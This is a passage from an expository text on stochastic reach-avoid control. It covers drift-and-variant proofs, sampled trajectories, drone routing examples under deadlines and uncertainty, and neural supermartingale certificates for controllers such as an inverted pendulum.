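Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani avoid the problem by applying the drift-and-variant rule, familiar from the random walk, directly in continuous time. The expected one-step change of a function V becomes its expected rate of change,

−U′(x)V′(x) + ½σ²V″(x).

For V = x², this equals −8x⁴ + 8x² + σ², which is negative when |x| is large. V may rise on average within a bounded region, because we need V only to rule out escape to infinity.

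The variant has to show a chance of progress from everywhere outside the target. The squared distance to +1 looks like a natural choice, but the policy pulls the cart away from +1 when x is between −1 and 0. At x = −0.5 and σ² = 0.4, the squared distance rises at an expected rate of 4.9. The paper bends it into

Q(x) = (1 − exp(−λ[(x − 1)² − ρ²]))/λ,

where ρ sets the width of the target and λ is a number to choose. Q is zero or negative only within ρ of +1. It flattens out at large distances, so a random move toward the target lowers Q by more than an equal move away raises it. For a large enough λ, this effect outweighs the pull toward −1 and Q falls on average everywhere outside the target. The paper's calculation, extended from σ² = 0.4 to any noise level, shows that λ > 1/σ² + 1/(2ρ²) is sufficient.

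The variance of Q over a short time is also bounded. Since Q falls on average, Cantelli's inequality implies that it falls by some fixed amount with a probability above a fixed positive number, as long as x stays in a bounded region. Together with V, this proves almost-sure arrival. With ρ = 0.1, λ must exceed 52.5 at σ² = 0.4, where the mean wait is 182 time units, and 60 at σ² = 0.1, where it is over 500 million. The proof changes very little between these two cases and provides no useful deadline.

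Under mild conditions, the system reaches a bounded open target with probability one from every starting state if and only if a suitable pair of functions exists for that target. The paper also finds such a pair by computer for a two-dimensional potential with several valleys. One simulated trajectory in this potential took about 557 time units to reach the target.

### Visits between samples

Even exact samples of a continuous trajectory can all miss the target. Brownian motion returns to zero at arbitrarily large times with probability one, but the probability that it is exactly at zero at any fixed positive time is zero. Sampling times are countable, so with probability one every sample misses, however short the interval between samples. *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses this example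 to show that a claim about repeated visits can be true of a continuous trajectory but false of its samples.

Missed visits can make the system appear to reach a target with some width later than it did, or make a run that entered a forbidden set look safe.

Their remedy is to store an extra bit with each sample, which is 1 if the trajectory visited the target at any time since the previous sample. The samples and bits together form the *interval-hit process*. For every continuous trajectory, closed target and sampling period, the trajectory visits the target at arbitrarily large times if and only if infinitely many bits are 1.

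The samples do not determine whether the path touched zero between them, but the model gives the probability. If Brownian motion is at x and, a time δ later, at y, with both values positive, the probability that it touched zero in between is exp(−2xy/δ). To derive this, reflect each path that touches zero after its first touch. The reflected paths end at −y, so the density of paths that touch zero and end at y equals the density of all paths that end at −y. For two samples at 0.5, one time unit apart, the probability is about 61 percent.

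The drift-and-variant rule can then be applied to the pairs of samples and bits. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues apply it to dX = −X dt + dW, sampled every half time unit, with the point zero as the target. They use one function as both drift and variant, equal to 0 when the bit is 1 and 1 + x² when the bit is 0. While the bit is 0, the function's expected next value never exceeds its current value. In each interval, the function also falls by at least 1/2 with probability at least 28 percent, because the trajectory either visits zero or moves closer to it. The process therefore visits zero infinitely often with probability one.

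Requirements about the order of events raise a further difficulty, because Brownian motion that reaches a boundary crosses it infinitely often in any following interval, however short, so there is no "next" crossing. The paper therefore uses separate thresholds for switching a label on and off, as a thermostat does. For example, a label could switch on when x reaches 1 and off when x falls to −1, which allows only finitely many switches in any bounded time.

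These theorems assume that the drift grows at most linearly with distance from the origin, so they do not directly cover the double well, whose drift grows with the cube of the distance.

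## A delivery drone with two routes and a deadline

The cart behind its hill arrives with probability one, but its average wait could be 500 million time units. A delivery usually has a deadline, and the best plan then depends on how the operator counts lateness. Suppose a drone can take two routes to a customer. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B takes 4 minutes with probability 0.9 and 50 minutes with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.6 minutes.

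| Criterion | Route A | Route B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 10 minutes | 8.6 minutes | B |
| Worst case | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | A |
| Chance of arriving within 5 minutes | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| Chance of arriving within 10 minutes | 1 | 0.9 | A |

An operator who makes this delivery a thousand times and pays by the minute should use route B, which saves about 1,400 minutes in total. But if the battery lasts only 30 minutes, one drone in ten on route B runs out of power before reaching the customer.

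*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) has a similar example about commuting. Driving has the shortest average time, 33 minutes, but can take 71 in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The train can be delayed any number of times. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) explains that an endless delay has probability zero but still rules out the train for anyone who needs a strict upper bound. A commuter who must be at work within 60 minutes can cycle, which takes 12 minutes longer than driving does on average.

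A plan that reacts to events can do better than any fixed choice. Suppose route B is slow only when a corridor three minutes into it is closed, and a drone that finds it closed flies back and takes route A. The slow trip then takes 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 minutes, and the mean falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 5.2 minutes. This plan has the lowest mean if the worst-case limit is 16 minutes or more, but only route A meets a limit between 10 and 16 minutes. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* studies how to minimize the mean under a worst-case limit, and finds this inherently harder than either problem alone.

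### Working backwards with probabilities

When the gusts are random, working backwards from the target gives each state a probability of success at each step, rather than the set of winning states it gave in the game against an opponent. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) developed this method for staying in a safe set, such as keeping several rooms within a temperature range when only one heater can run at a time. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) extended it to reach-avoid problems.

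Let Vₙ(x) be the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps from state x without first entering the forbidden set. In the form that Držajić, Kariotoglou and colleagues use in *Semidefinite Programming for Stochastic Reach-Avoid*, but counting the steps left instead of the time elapsed, the recursion is:

- V₀(x) is 1 in the target and 0 everywhere else.
- Vₙ₊₁(x) is 1 in the target and 0 in the forbidden set. In every other state it is the maximum over u of E[Vₙ(f(x, u, d))], where d is the random disturbance.

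Choosing the maximising u at each state and step gives the best policy. A best policy always exists if there are finitely many controls. With infinitely many controls, Abate and colleagues require a compactness condition, because otherwise the controller might approach the best probability without attaining it.

Here is a small map for the drone. It starts at S, and the landing pad is G.

| | West | East |
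|---|---|---|
| North row | A | B |
| Middle row | S (start) | G (pad) |
| South row | X (forbidden) | |

Each minute the drone flies to a neighbouring cell. The wind blows from the north, so flights north or south always succeed. On a flight east or west, there is a 0.2 probability that a gust pushes the drone into the cell south of where it started; otherwise it reaches the intended cell. The drone can fly straight from S to G in one minute at the risk of ending up in X, or go around through A and B in three minutes.

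1. *One minute left.* From S, flying east succeeds with probability 0.8. From B, flying south always succeeds. From A, the pad is too far away.
2. *Two minutes left.* From A, flying east leads to B with probability 0.8, and from there the drone is sure to land. With probability 0.2 a gust pushes it down to S, where it has one minute to try the direct flight. The total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. From S, the direct flight is still the only option, with probability 0.8.
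3. *Three minutes left.* From S, flying north takes the drone to A with two minutes left, so its chance is 0.96. Flying east still gives 0.8.

| Minutes left | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, fly east | 0 | 1, fly south |
| 2 | 0.8, fly east | 0.96, fly east | 1, fly south |
| 3 | 0.96, fly north | 0.96, fly east | 1, fly south |

The best action at S therefore depends on how much time is left. With three minutes left the drone should go around, and with one or two it should risk the direct flight. A policy that always flies east from S arrives within three minutes with probability 0.8, and so does a policy that always flies north. Only a policy that switches based on the time left achieves 0.96. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, use time-varying policies for this reason, and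 note that adding the time to the state has the same effect.

The drone also has to see where it is. Any sequence of moves fixed before take-off achieves at most 0.8, because the last move has to be east after a gust and south otherwise. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) treats fixing the route in advance and choosing it during the trip as two versions of the on-time arrival problem. In the second version, the best policy may pass through the same place twice, as the drone does when a gust returns it to S.

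Every two extra minutes allow one more attempt to go around, which divides the chance of failure by five. The chance of failure is 20 percent with one minute, 4 percent with three and 0.8 percent with five. No deadline makes arrival certain, because a gust could blow on every attempt.

### The shortest path on average

Without a deadline, the operator might minimise the mean arrival time instead. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, study the general problem, in which each step has a cost c(i, u) that depends on the state i and the control u. If p(i, u, j) is the probability of moving from i to j, the lowest expected total cost J satisfies

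J(i) = min over u of [c(i, u) + Σⱼ p(i, u, j) · J(j)], with J = 0 at the target.

When every minute adds 1 to the total being minimized, J is the lowest expected hitting time. The problem goes back to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. They turned it into a problem with a fixed target by treating the positions of pursuer and target together as the state.

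Eaton and Zadeh also introduced the idea of a *proper* policy, which reaches the target with probability one from every starting state. If the drone could never leave X, no policy would be proper, so suppose for now that a crew takes L minutes to retrieve a drone from X and put it back at S. Going around takes 3.5 minutes on average, since a gust sometimes forces a second attempt. Always flying direct takes J minutes on average, where J = 1 + 0.2(L + J), so J = 1.25 + 0.25L. Flying direct is therefore faster on average exactly when retrieval takes less than nine minutes.

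A drone that always flies north from S and south from A never arrives, so this policy is *improper*. At a cost of 1 per minute, its total cost is infinite. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that the equation has exactly one solution when at least one proper policy exists, every improper policy has infinite cost from some state, and the controls satisfy a compactness condition. Repeated substitution then converges to that solution from any first guess, and choosing the minimising control in every state gives a proper policy with the lowest cost.

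### A controller that delays forever

Suppose X is permanent again and the controller maximises the probability of reaching the pad, however long it takes. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) calls this problem MAXPROB and defines a dead end as a state, such as X, from which no policy can reach the goal.

The highest probability of eventual arrival, h, is 1 at S, A and B, because the drone can keep going around until no gust interferes. Suppose the controller computes h correctly and at each state picks any action with the highest expected value of h. At A, flying east gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and flying south leads to S, where h is also 1. A controller that breaks this tie in favour of flying south will shuttle between S and A forever, so its actual chance of arriving is zero even though the computed chance is always 1.

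The calculation of h can go wrong too. Suppose a building fills cell B. The only way to the pad is now the direct flight, so the true probability is 0.8 from both S and A. The equations are

h(S) = max(0.8, h(A)) and h(A) = h(S),

and any common value from 0.8 to 1 satisfies them. Repeated substitution starting from a guess of zero finds 0.8. Starting from a guess of 1, it stays at 1 and so reports certain arrival where one flight in five ends in X. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with the same fault, a loop that costs nothing next to an exit with a reward. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, study such loops in general and find that the standard algorithms may fail to converge to the best cost and that an improper policy may even be optimal. For MAXPROB, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* gives an algorithm that converges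 to the true probabilities from any first guess.

A common remedy for endless delay is to add a small positive cost to every step. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) explains that proper policies then stay proper, while every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. The added cost must be small enough not to change the goal. On the original map, let arrival be worth 1 and each minute cost c. Going around is worth 1 − 3.5c and the direct flight is worth 0.8 − c, so a cost above 0.08 per minute would make the controller accept the 20 percent risk of ending up in X to save time.

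In some problems with infinitely many states, each further delay strictly improves the chance of success. Suppose fog is thinning and a launch after n minutes succeeds with probability n/(n + 1). Waiting another minute is always better, but a drone that always waits never arrives, so no best policy exists. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) has an example in which the state is a randomly multiplying population. The controller can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1/2 by postponing one move longer and longer, but the probability is zero if it postpones the move forever. A penalty for each minute of waiting also solves the fog problem. If the penalty for a failed launch equals that for 100 minutes of waiting, the drone should wait nine minutes and then launch.

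### When the gust probability is uncertain

All these numbers depend on the gust probability of 0.2, which someone has to estimate. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *robust* version, an opponent picks those probabilities from a given set, and in an *interval* version, the set gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. The recursion gains one step, which finds the worst allowed probabilities for each control before the best control is chosen.

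Suppose the gust probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3. With one minute left at S, the direct flight has a worst-case success probability of 0.7. With two minutes left at A, the worst-case probability is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so with three minutes left at S the drone can guarantee a success probability of at least 0.91. If the interval shrinks to the single value 0.2, the guarantee is 0.96 again. If the interval widens to include everything from 0 to 1, the opponent can choose a gust every time, and the guarantee falls to zero.

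In this model the opponent may pick a new gust probability each time the drone repeats an action in the same cell, which can be too pessimistic if the true probability is fixed but unknown. Suppose a different route works only if a gust blows on the first leg and none blows on the second. With a fixed gust probability g between 0.1 and 0.3, the chance of success is g(1 − g), which is at least 0.09. An opponent who may change g between legs chooses 0.1 and then 0.3, which gives a lower but still valid guarantee of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

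Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, study systems with continuous states that face both noise and an opponent, for uses such as air traffic control. The opponent sees the control before acting, which makes the computed probability more conservative. But under continuity and compactness conditions, it also means that both sides have best strategies without randomisation. If both sides acted at once, they might need to randomise, as the snowball thrower did.

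### A computed guarantee under unknown noise

Badings and colleagues use interval models for linear systems with known equations but an unknown noise distribution. Their method turns a continuous system into a finite one.

1. Divide the state space into cells. A cell counts as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the target, and as forbidden if any part of it touches the unsafe region.
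2. Let each action be a point to aim for. An action is available in a cell only if the controller could steer every state in that cell to the point in one step without noise. The next state is then the point plus noise, so the same probabilities apply to the whole cell.
3. From samples of the noise, compute an interval for the probability of landing in each cell.
4. Solve the interval model for the policy with the best worst case.

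The result contains two probabilities. One is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, and the other is the confidence, 99 percent in all the experiments, that the samples were representative enough for this bound to hold.

The difficulty is the size of the model. In the first test, a two-dimensional system had to reach a central square within 16 steps without leaving a larger one. With 41 × 41 cells, the model had 39.8 million transitions. The study reduces this number by first adding a simple stabilising controller, so that the actions need to supply only a limited correction. Limiting the correction to a third of the full control range cut the model to 15.8 million transitions and barely weakened the guarantee. Limiting it to a sixth cut the model to 4.0 million but weakened the guarantee considerably.

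The second test was a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables, 3,200 cells and two arrangements of goal and obstacles. Here the correction could use up to 80 percent of the control range.

| Arrangement | Method | Transitions | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser pulls toward the goal | Full control | 1.6 million | 0.80 |
| Stabiliser pulls toward the goal | Stabiliser plus limited correction | 280,000 | 0.79 |
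| Stabiliser pulls toward an obstacle | Full control | 2.1 million | 0.86 |
| Stabiliser pulls toward an obstacle | Stabiliser plus limited correction | 330,000 | 0.0072 |

In the last row, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful because the stabiliser steers the craft into the unsafe region. The bound is still correct, and simulated flights confirm that the controller itself performs badly.

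### Learning the probability instead

The 3,200 cells cover four state variables, so each variable has only about seven or eight values. For larger systems, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) trains a neural network to approximate the highest reach-avoid probability. The method adds the time left to the state, freezes each run when it enters the target or the forbidden set, and gives a reward of 1 if the run is in the target at the deadline. The expected total reward is exactly the reach-avoid probability, so standard trial-and-error learning methods apply.

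The first test compared three training methods on a point that moves at a speed of up to 1 under Brownian noise and has to reach x = 2 within two time units. The highest achievable probability of success is known exactly, and from x = 0 it is about 63 percent. Each method ran ten times with different random seeds.

- *Trial and error* found a good policy in all ten runs, but its probabilities were less accurate.
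- *Fitting the equation*, which trains the network to satisfy the continuous-time version of the recursion at sampled points, found a good policy in only four runs.
- *Trial and error first, then the equation* found a good policy in all ten runs, with probabilities about as accurate as those of the four successful equation runs.

The six failed runs satisfied the equation about as well as the successful ones. They had converged to nearly trivial functions that also came close to meeting the boundary conditions but bore little relation to the true probability. Comparing the network's values with what happened along simulated trajectories revealed the error. Small equation errors at sampled points are therefore weak evidence that a learned probability is right.

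The second test used a car that had to enter and hold a controlled slide without spinning or leaving the road. Its state has seven variables plus the time left, so a grid with 100 values for each would need 10¹⁶ cells. Hoshino and Nakahira compared the learned probabilities with success rates in simulation. The mean squared error was 0.0657 for trial and error alone and 0.0586 for the combined method, or typical errors of about 26 and 24 percentage points. The combined method was more accurate mainly in states far from those the car had visited in training, and less accurate close to them.

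The paper also proves that the error in the learned probability is small if the network satisfies the equation and boundary conditions closely enough, but the theorem does not give the value of a constant in the error bound. The learned values can guide a controller, but with errors of this size they cannot guarantee a probability of arrival. A guarantee needs a proven lower bound on that probability, either from a finite model like that of Badings and colleagues or from a certificate that avoids solving the recursion.

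## A pendulum balanced by a neural network

A certificate lets researchers bound the probability of reaching the goal without solving the recursion, but nobody can write one by hand for a neural controller with thousands of weights. Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as the certificate and have a computer check it. They usually test this method on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor at its hinge keeps it upright.

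In the version that Lechner and colleagues used, the state consists of the angle from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity. Each step follows

next velocity = 0.9 × velocity + 0.75 sin(angle) + 8u + 0.002w₁,

next angle = angle + 0.05 × next velocity + 0.005w₂.

The torque u lies between −1 and 1. The disturbances w₁ and w₂ are random numbers between −1 and 1 that are most often near zero. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). At the start, the absolute values of the pendulum's angle and velocity add up to at most 0.5. The target is the set of states where this sum is at most 0.2.

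The second network serves as V in the ranking theorem, so its output must fall by at least ε per step on average outside the target. The computer found and checked such a network in 176 seconds. The check proves that the pendulum reaches the target with probability one under the modelled noise, provided it never leaves the region the computer checked. Lechner and colleagues also computed ε and mapped the resulting bounds on the mean arrival time.

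The control task is easy because the motor is about ten times as strong as gravity and the noise is small. A hand-written rule can aim for an angular velocity of 0.45 toward upright until the angle is at most 0.19, and then aim for zero velocity. This brings the pendulum into the target within 19 steps, regardless of the noise. It is harder to prove a guarantee for a neural network controller.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

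A ranking supermartingale cannot limit the chance of touching a forbidden set on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, add a danger level to V. To prove success with probability at least p, set L = 1/(1 − p). A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

- V is non-negative everywhere.
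- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least L at every forbidden state.
- For some ε > 0, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε from every state x outside the target where V(x) ≤ L.

For p = 0.9, L is 10, so V must grow at least tenfold before the system can reach a forbidden state.

1. *Freeze the run.* Stop each run when it enters the target or when V reaches L, whichever comes first. Let Xₖ equal V while the run continues, 0 after it enters the target and L after it reaches the danger level. These replacements never increase the value, so Xₖ still falls by at least ε on average while the run continues.
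2. *Every run ends.* By the ranking theorem, the run stops with probability one, after at most V(x)/ε steps on average. (The paper's appendix omits the division by ε.)
3. *Few runs end in danger.* As with the drift function for the fair walk, the probability of reaching the danger level L is at most V(x)/L. Since V(x) is at most 1, this is at most 1/L = 1 − p, and all other runs enter the target without touching a forbidden state. ∎

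The same argument also gives a deadline. Let D be the probability that the run has reached the danger level by step n, and let C be the probability that it is still going after step n. Counting the average falls of Xₖ as well as its final value gives

L · D + εn · C ≤ V(x) ≤ 1.

Once n is at least L/ε, the left side is at least L(D + C), so D + C is at most 1 − p. The system therefore reaches the target safely by step L/ε with probability at least p. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, the deadline is 500 steps. The result requires a value for ε, but Žikelić and colleagues report only probabilities.

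The choice of V matters a great deal. If there is a cliff 30 units from home, the random walk that starts 10 units from home and steps toward home with probability 0.6 has an exact probability of 99.97 percent of getting home before reaching the cliff.

| V at distance x | Guaranteed probability | Guaranteed by step |
|---|---|---|
| x/10 | 66.7% | 150 |
| 1.4ˣ⁻¹⁰ | 99.88% | About 1.5 million |

The exponential function rises steeply toward the cliff, which gives it a high danger level. It is nearly flat close to home, so it falls very slowly there and its deadline is poor.

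This method cannot prove success with probability one when there is a forbidden set, because L would be infinite. Without a forbidden set, the fourth condition must hold everywhere outside the target, and V becomes an ordinary ranking supermartingale.

### The learner and the verifier

To find V, Žikelić and colleagues alternate between a *learner*, which trains networks, and a *verifier*, which checks them.

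1. Reinforcement learning produces a first controller, with a reward in the target and a penalty in the forbidden set.
2. The learner trains V and the controller together on a finite set of states. The training loss grows with every violation of the four conditions, and the learner estimates the expected next value of V by averaging over sampled disturbances.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole region.
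4. If the check fails, the verifier passes the states where it failed to the learner as counterexamples and makes its grid finer. The loop then returns to step 2.

The loop ends when it finds a proof or runs out of time. As with the search for polynomial certificates, failure to find a proof is inconclusive. The loop doesn't need to check that V is positive, because the last layer of V can only output positive numbers.

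Lechner and colleagues used the same loop with a fixed controller. Training the controller too can move it toward behaviour that is easier to prove correct.

### Checking infinitely many states

The verifier evaluates the average fall of V only at grid points, but the proof must cover every state. *Lipschitz constants* limit how much the average fall can differ between a grid point and the states near it. A function has Lipschitz constant c if moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most cr. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be Lipschitz constants for the system's equations, the controller and V, and suppose every state lies within τ of a grid point.

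Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the control by at most L_π · τ and the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The value of V at the next state therefore changes by at most L_V · L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and V at the present state changes by at most L_V · τ. The sum of these two changes is

τK, where K = L_V · (L_f(1 + L_π) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK on average from every grid point, it falls from every state in between.

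For example, take the system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), with w uniform between −1 and 1, the target |x| < 2 and V = |x|. Outside the target, V falls by 0.1|x| on average. The next state changes by 0.9 times any change in x, so K = 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With τ = 0.1, the 80 grid points ±2.1, ±2.3, …, ±9.9 cover every state outside the target up to |x| = 10. The smallest average fall at these points is 0.21, which exceeds τK = 0.19, so checking them proves that V falls on average at every state they cover.

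The check weakens the time bound. It guarantees a fall of only 0.21 − 0.19 = 0.02 per step, which bounds the mean arrival time from x = 10 by 500 steps instead of 50. Halving the spacing improves the bound to 91 steps but doubles the number of points.

The expected next value of V also needs a proven bound, because an average over samples could be too low by chance. The verifier divides the range of the disturbance into cells and finds an upper bound on V in each cell using *interval arithmetic*, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and produces a range that contains every possible output. The verifier then multiplies each bound by the probability of its cell and adds the results. Suppose V at the next state were w², with w distributed like the pendulum's disturbances. Four equal cells would give an upper bound of 0.44 and twenty would give 0.20, while the true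 mean is 0.17.

The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in the grid for the vessel's value function. Steep networks need even more points because a larger K requires a smaller τ, so the learner also penalises large Lipschitz constants.

Refining only the cells where the check fails sometimes saves time. In Lechner and colleagues' tests, it cut the time for the pendulum from 2,020 seconds to 176, but on their other task, a two-dimensional linear system with limited control, it raised the time from 559 seconds to 3,007.

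### What the 2022 method certified

Žikelić and colleagues tested three tasks, each with two state variables, bounded random noise and a three-hour time limit. In the first, a linear system with limited control had to reach a central square. In the second, the pendulum had to reach a small range of angles and velocities around upright without tipping too far outward. In the third, an agent had to pass between two obstacles.

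For comparison, they trained an ordinary ranking supermartingale without regard to the forbidden set, then calculated what probability they could prove from its values.

| Task | Ranking supermartingale | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Obstacles | Failed | 90.4% |

For the pendulum's ranking supermartingale, the lowest value of V in the forbidden set was about 1.9 times the highest starting value. For the reach-avoid supermartingale, the ratio was nearly 13. Including the forbidden set in the training loss makes V rise steeply where the proof requires it.

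These percentages are lower bounds and can be far below the best possible guarantee. In the linear task, every starting state is within 0.05 of the target, and the noise moves the state by at most 0.01 per step. A constant push of 0.2 toward the centre therefore brings every starting state into the target in one step, whatever the noise. The best possible guarantee is certain arrival after one step, while the certified probability is 93.3 percent.

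A second experiment started with controllers given only a fifth of the usual reinforcement learning. With the controller fixed, the method failed to certify any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the controller, it certified 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for the obstacles, but it still failed on the pendulum. Žikelić and colleagues conclude that the loop can repair a flawed controller if the controller is decent to begin with.

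### Certificates in continuous time

A real pendulum moves continuously, so a proof for a model with time steps does not automatically apply to it. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) replaces the expected change of V per step with its expected rate of change, as in the drift-and-variant proof for the cart behind its hill. This rate involves second derivatives of V, so the network must be smooth. The other conditions stay the same, and the ratio between the starting level and the danger level again gives the probability.

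Their verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound V and its rate of change over whole cells, so it doesn't need to add a Lipschitz margin. For the pendulum, it started with 400 divisions per variable, or 160,000 cells, and split the cells where the check failed. Each check took about 15 seconds, and a run needed about three checks.

In this version, the pendulum starts within 45 degrees of hanging straight down. It must have at least a 90 percent chance of coming within 90 degrees of upright, at an angular velocity of at most 4, without entering a forbidden set of fast over-rotations. The motor is about eight times as strong as gravity, so it can lift the pendulum without swinging it back and forth.

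Neustroev and colleagues also state that after arriving, the pendulum stays in the target forever with probability at least 90 percent. This cannot be true of their model, in which Brownian noise of constant strength acts on the angular velocity. In each second the pendulum spends in the target, the noise has at least a fixed positive chance of knocking it out, so the pendulum eventually leaves with probability one. The proof treats V as a supermartingale after arrival, but the conditions allow V to rise on average in the innermost part of the target. The reach-avoid bound doesn't depend on that step.

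The reach-avoid bound assumes that the pendulum stays inside the checked region until it reaches the goal. Brownian noise can break this assumption by pushing the angular velocity past any limit. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by including the edge of the region in the forbidden set, since a continuous trajectory has to cross the edge to leave.

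### Putting the proof into the training loss

A network trained on sampled states may satisfy the conditions at every sample and still violate them in between. Kong and colleagues instead use interval bounds to limit how badly any state in a cell could violate a condition. The training loss is the sum of these limits over all cells. Training can lower the loss because the bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights. If the loss reaches zero, every condition holds at every state, and no separate verification is needed.

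During training, the method splits the cells with the largest remaining violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. If a network satisfies all the conditions with some margin, its loss reaches zero once the cells are small enough, but training isn't guaranteed to find such a network.

To measure how computation grows with the number of dimensions, the study used a system that extends to any number of them, with noise proportional to the state and a fixed linear controller. The certified probability was 95 percent in each case.

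| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Neustroev and colleagues' method ran out of memory in three dimensions. It was faster on the two-dimensional pendulum, taking 129 seconds compared with 423, even though it used five times as many cells.

Training the controller together with its certificate is harder, and the largest systems in these tests had three state variables. The pendulum took about five minutes, and the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, took four hours. A simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to change from near-hover to forward flight, took the longest, at 23 hours. The certified probability was again 95 percent, and every simulated run succeeded.

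These probabilities hold for continuous trajectories of the model with exactly the assumed noise. The paper gives no arrival times, but the argument for L/ε steps also applies here. If V falls at an average rate of at least r while the run continues, the system reaches its goal by time L/r with at least the guaranteed probability.

### Ten dimensions from samples

Kong and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't use cells. They train V in the usual way, freeze everything except the last layer, and choose that layer's weights so that all conditions hold at a large random sample of states. The conditions are linear in these weights, so a standard solver can find the best weights quickly. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of dimensions.

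The method took 94 seconds on the ten-dimensional version of the test system, using a million samples. The certificate gives a probability of success above 99.999 percent, but only if its conditions hold everywhere. The method proves only, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that a point drawn from the sampling distribution violates them with probability at most 0.013 percent.

In ten dimensions, a set this small in volume can still be wide. The region is a cube 200 units wide, and the goal is a cube 50 units wide at its centre. Under the sampling distribution used, the exception could be a cube about 85 units wide around the goal. Every successful run would then have to cross states where V might not fall. The result therefore bounds the volume where the certificate may be wrong, but not the probability of reaching the goal.

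### Certificates that depend on time

Neustroev and colleagues' definition allows V, the target and the forbidden set to change over time, although their two experiments don't use this option. A time-varying V can directly prove that the system meets a deadline if we treat every state outside the target as forbidden at that time.

The random walk with p = 0.6 shows how well this can work. Let x be the distance from home after k steps, and take

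V(x, k) = bˣ / mᵏ, with b = √1.5 ≈ 1.225 and m = 0.6/b + 0.4b ≈ 0.980.

Each step multiplies the average of bˣ by m, but V also divides by one more factor of m, so V starts at b¹⁰ and stays constant on average until the walk reaches home. If the walk has not reached home by step 500, V is at least b/m⁵⁰⁰. The probability of missing this deadline is therefore at most b⁹ · m⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.02 percent, compared with 0.4 percent from the ranking supermartingale's exponential bound. V does not have to fall strictly here, because every run ends at the deadline.

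### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces a candidate certificate as a by-product. Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the target and nothing if it first enters the forbidden set, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ slightly below one. The *value function* W(x) is the expected reward from state x. Outside both sets it satisfies

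W(x) = γ · E[W(next state)].

The expected next value is thus W(x)/γ, which is larger than W(x) wherever W is positive. So 1 − W falls on average, and it equals 1, its maximum, on the forbidden set. After rescaling, it is a reach-avoid supermartingale for any danger level slightly below that maximum, and the probability it proves is close to W at the starting state.

A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. If the two sides differ by up to e, the network's value is guaranteed to rise on average only where it exceeds e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the error must be less than 0.005 to guarantee this at a state with a value of 0.5. Discount factors closer to one penalise delay less but leave even less room for error. A learned value function is a reasonable starting point for the learner, but a verifier must still check it.

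### Systems with contact

The finite check is harder if the pendulum can hit a stop and bounce back. Starting from two nearly identical states, the pendulum may hit the stop during the next step in one case and just miss it in the other, so the next velocities have opposite signs. The equations then have no Lipschitz constant, so a check at grid points proves nothing about the states in between.

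The proof of the reach-avoid bound still works because it uses only the average change of V from each state, without comparing neighbouring states. A verifier can therefore bound V over a whole cell, using the worse outcome where the cell contains both kinds of state. In continuous time, V must also not increase at impact. If the pendulum keeps 80 percent of its speed when it bounces, this holds for any V that depends only on angle and speed and increases with speed.

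## A neural-network car in the 2026 verification competition

*Forward set propagation* takes a set of possible starting states, computes a set containing every state the system can be in after one control step, and repeats this until the deadline. If the final set lies inside the target, the closed loop is certain to reach the target by then. This method doesn't need a certificate such as the pendulum's V, which has to satisfy its conditions over a whole region of states.

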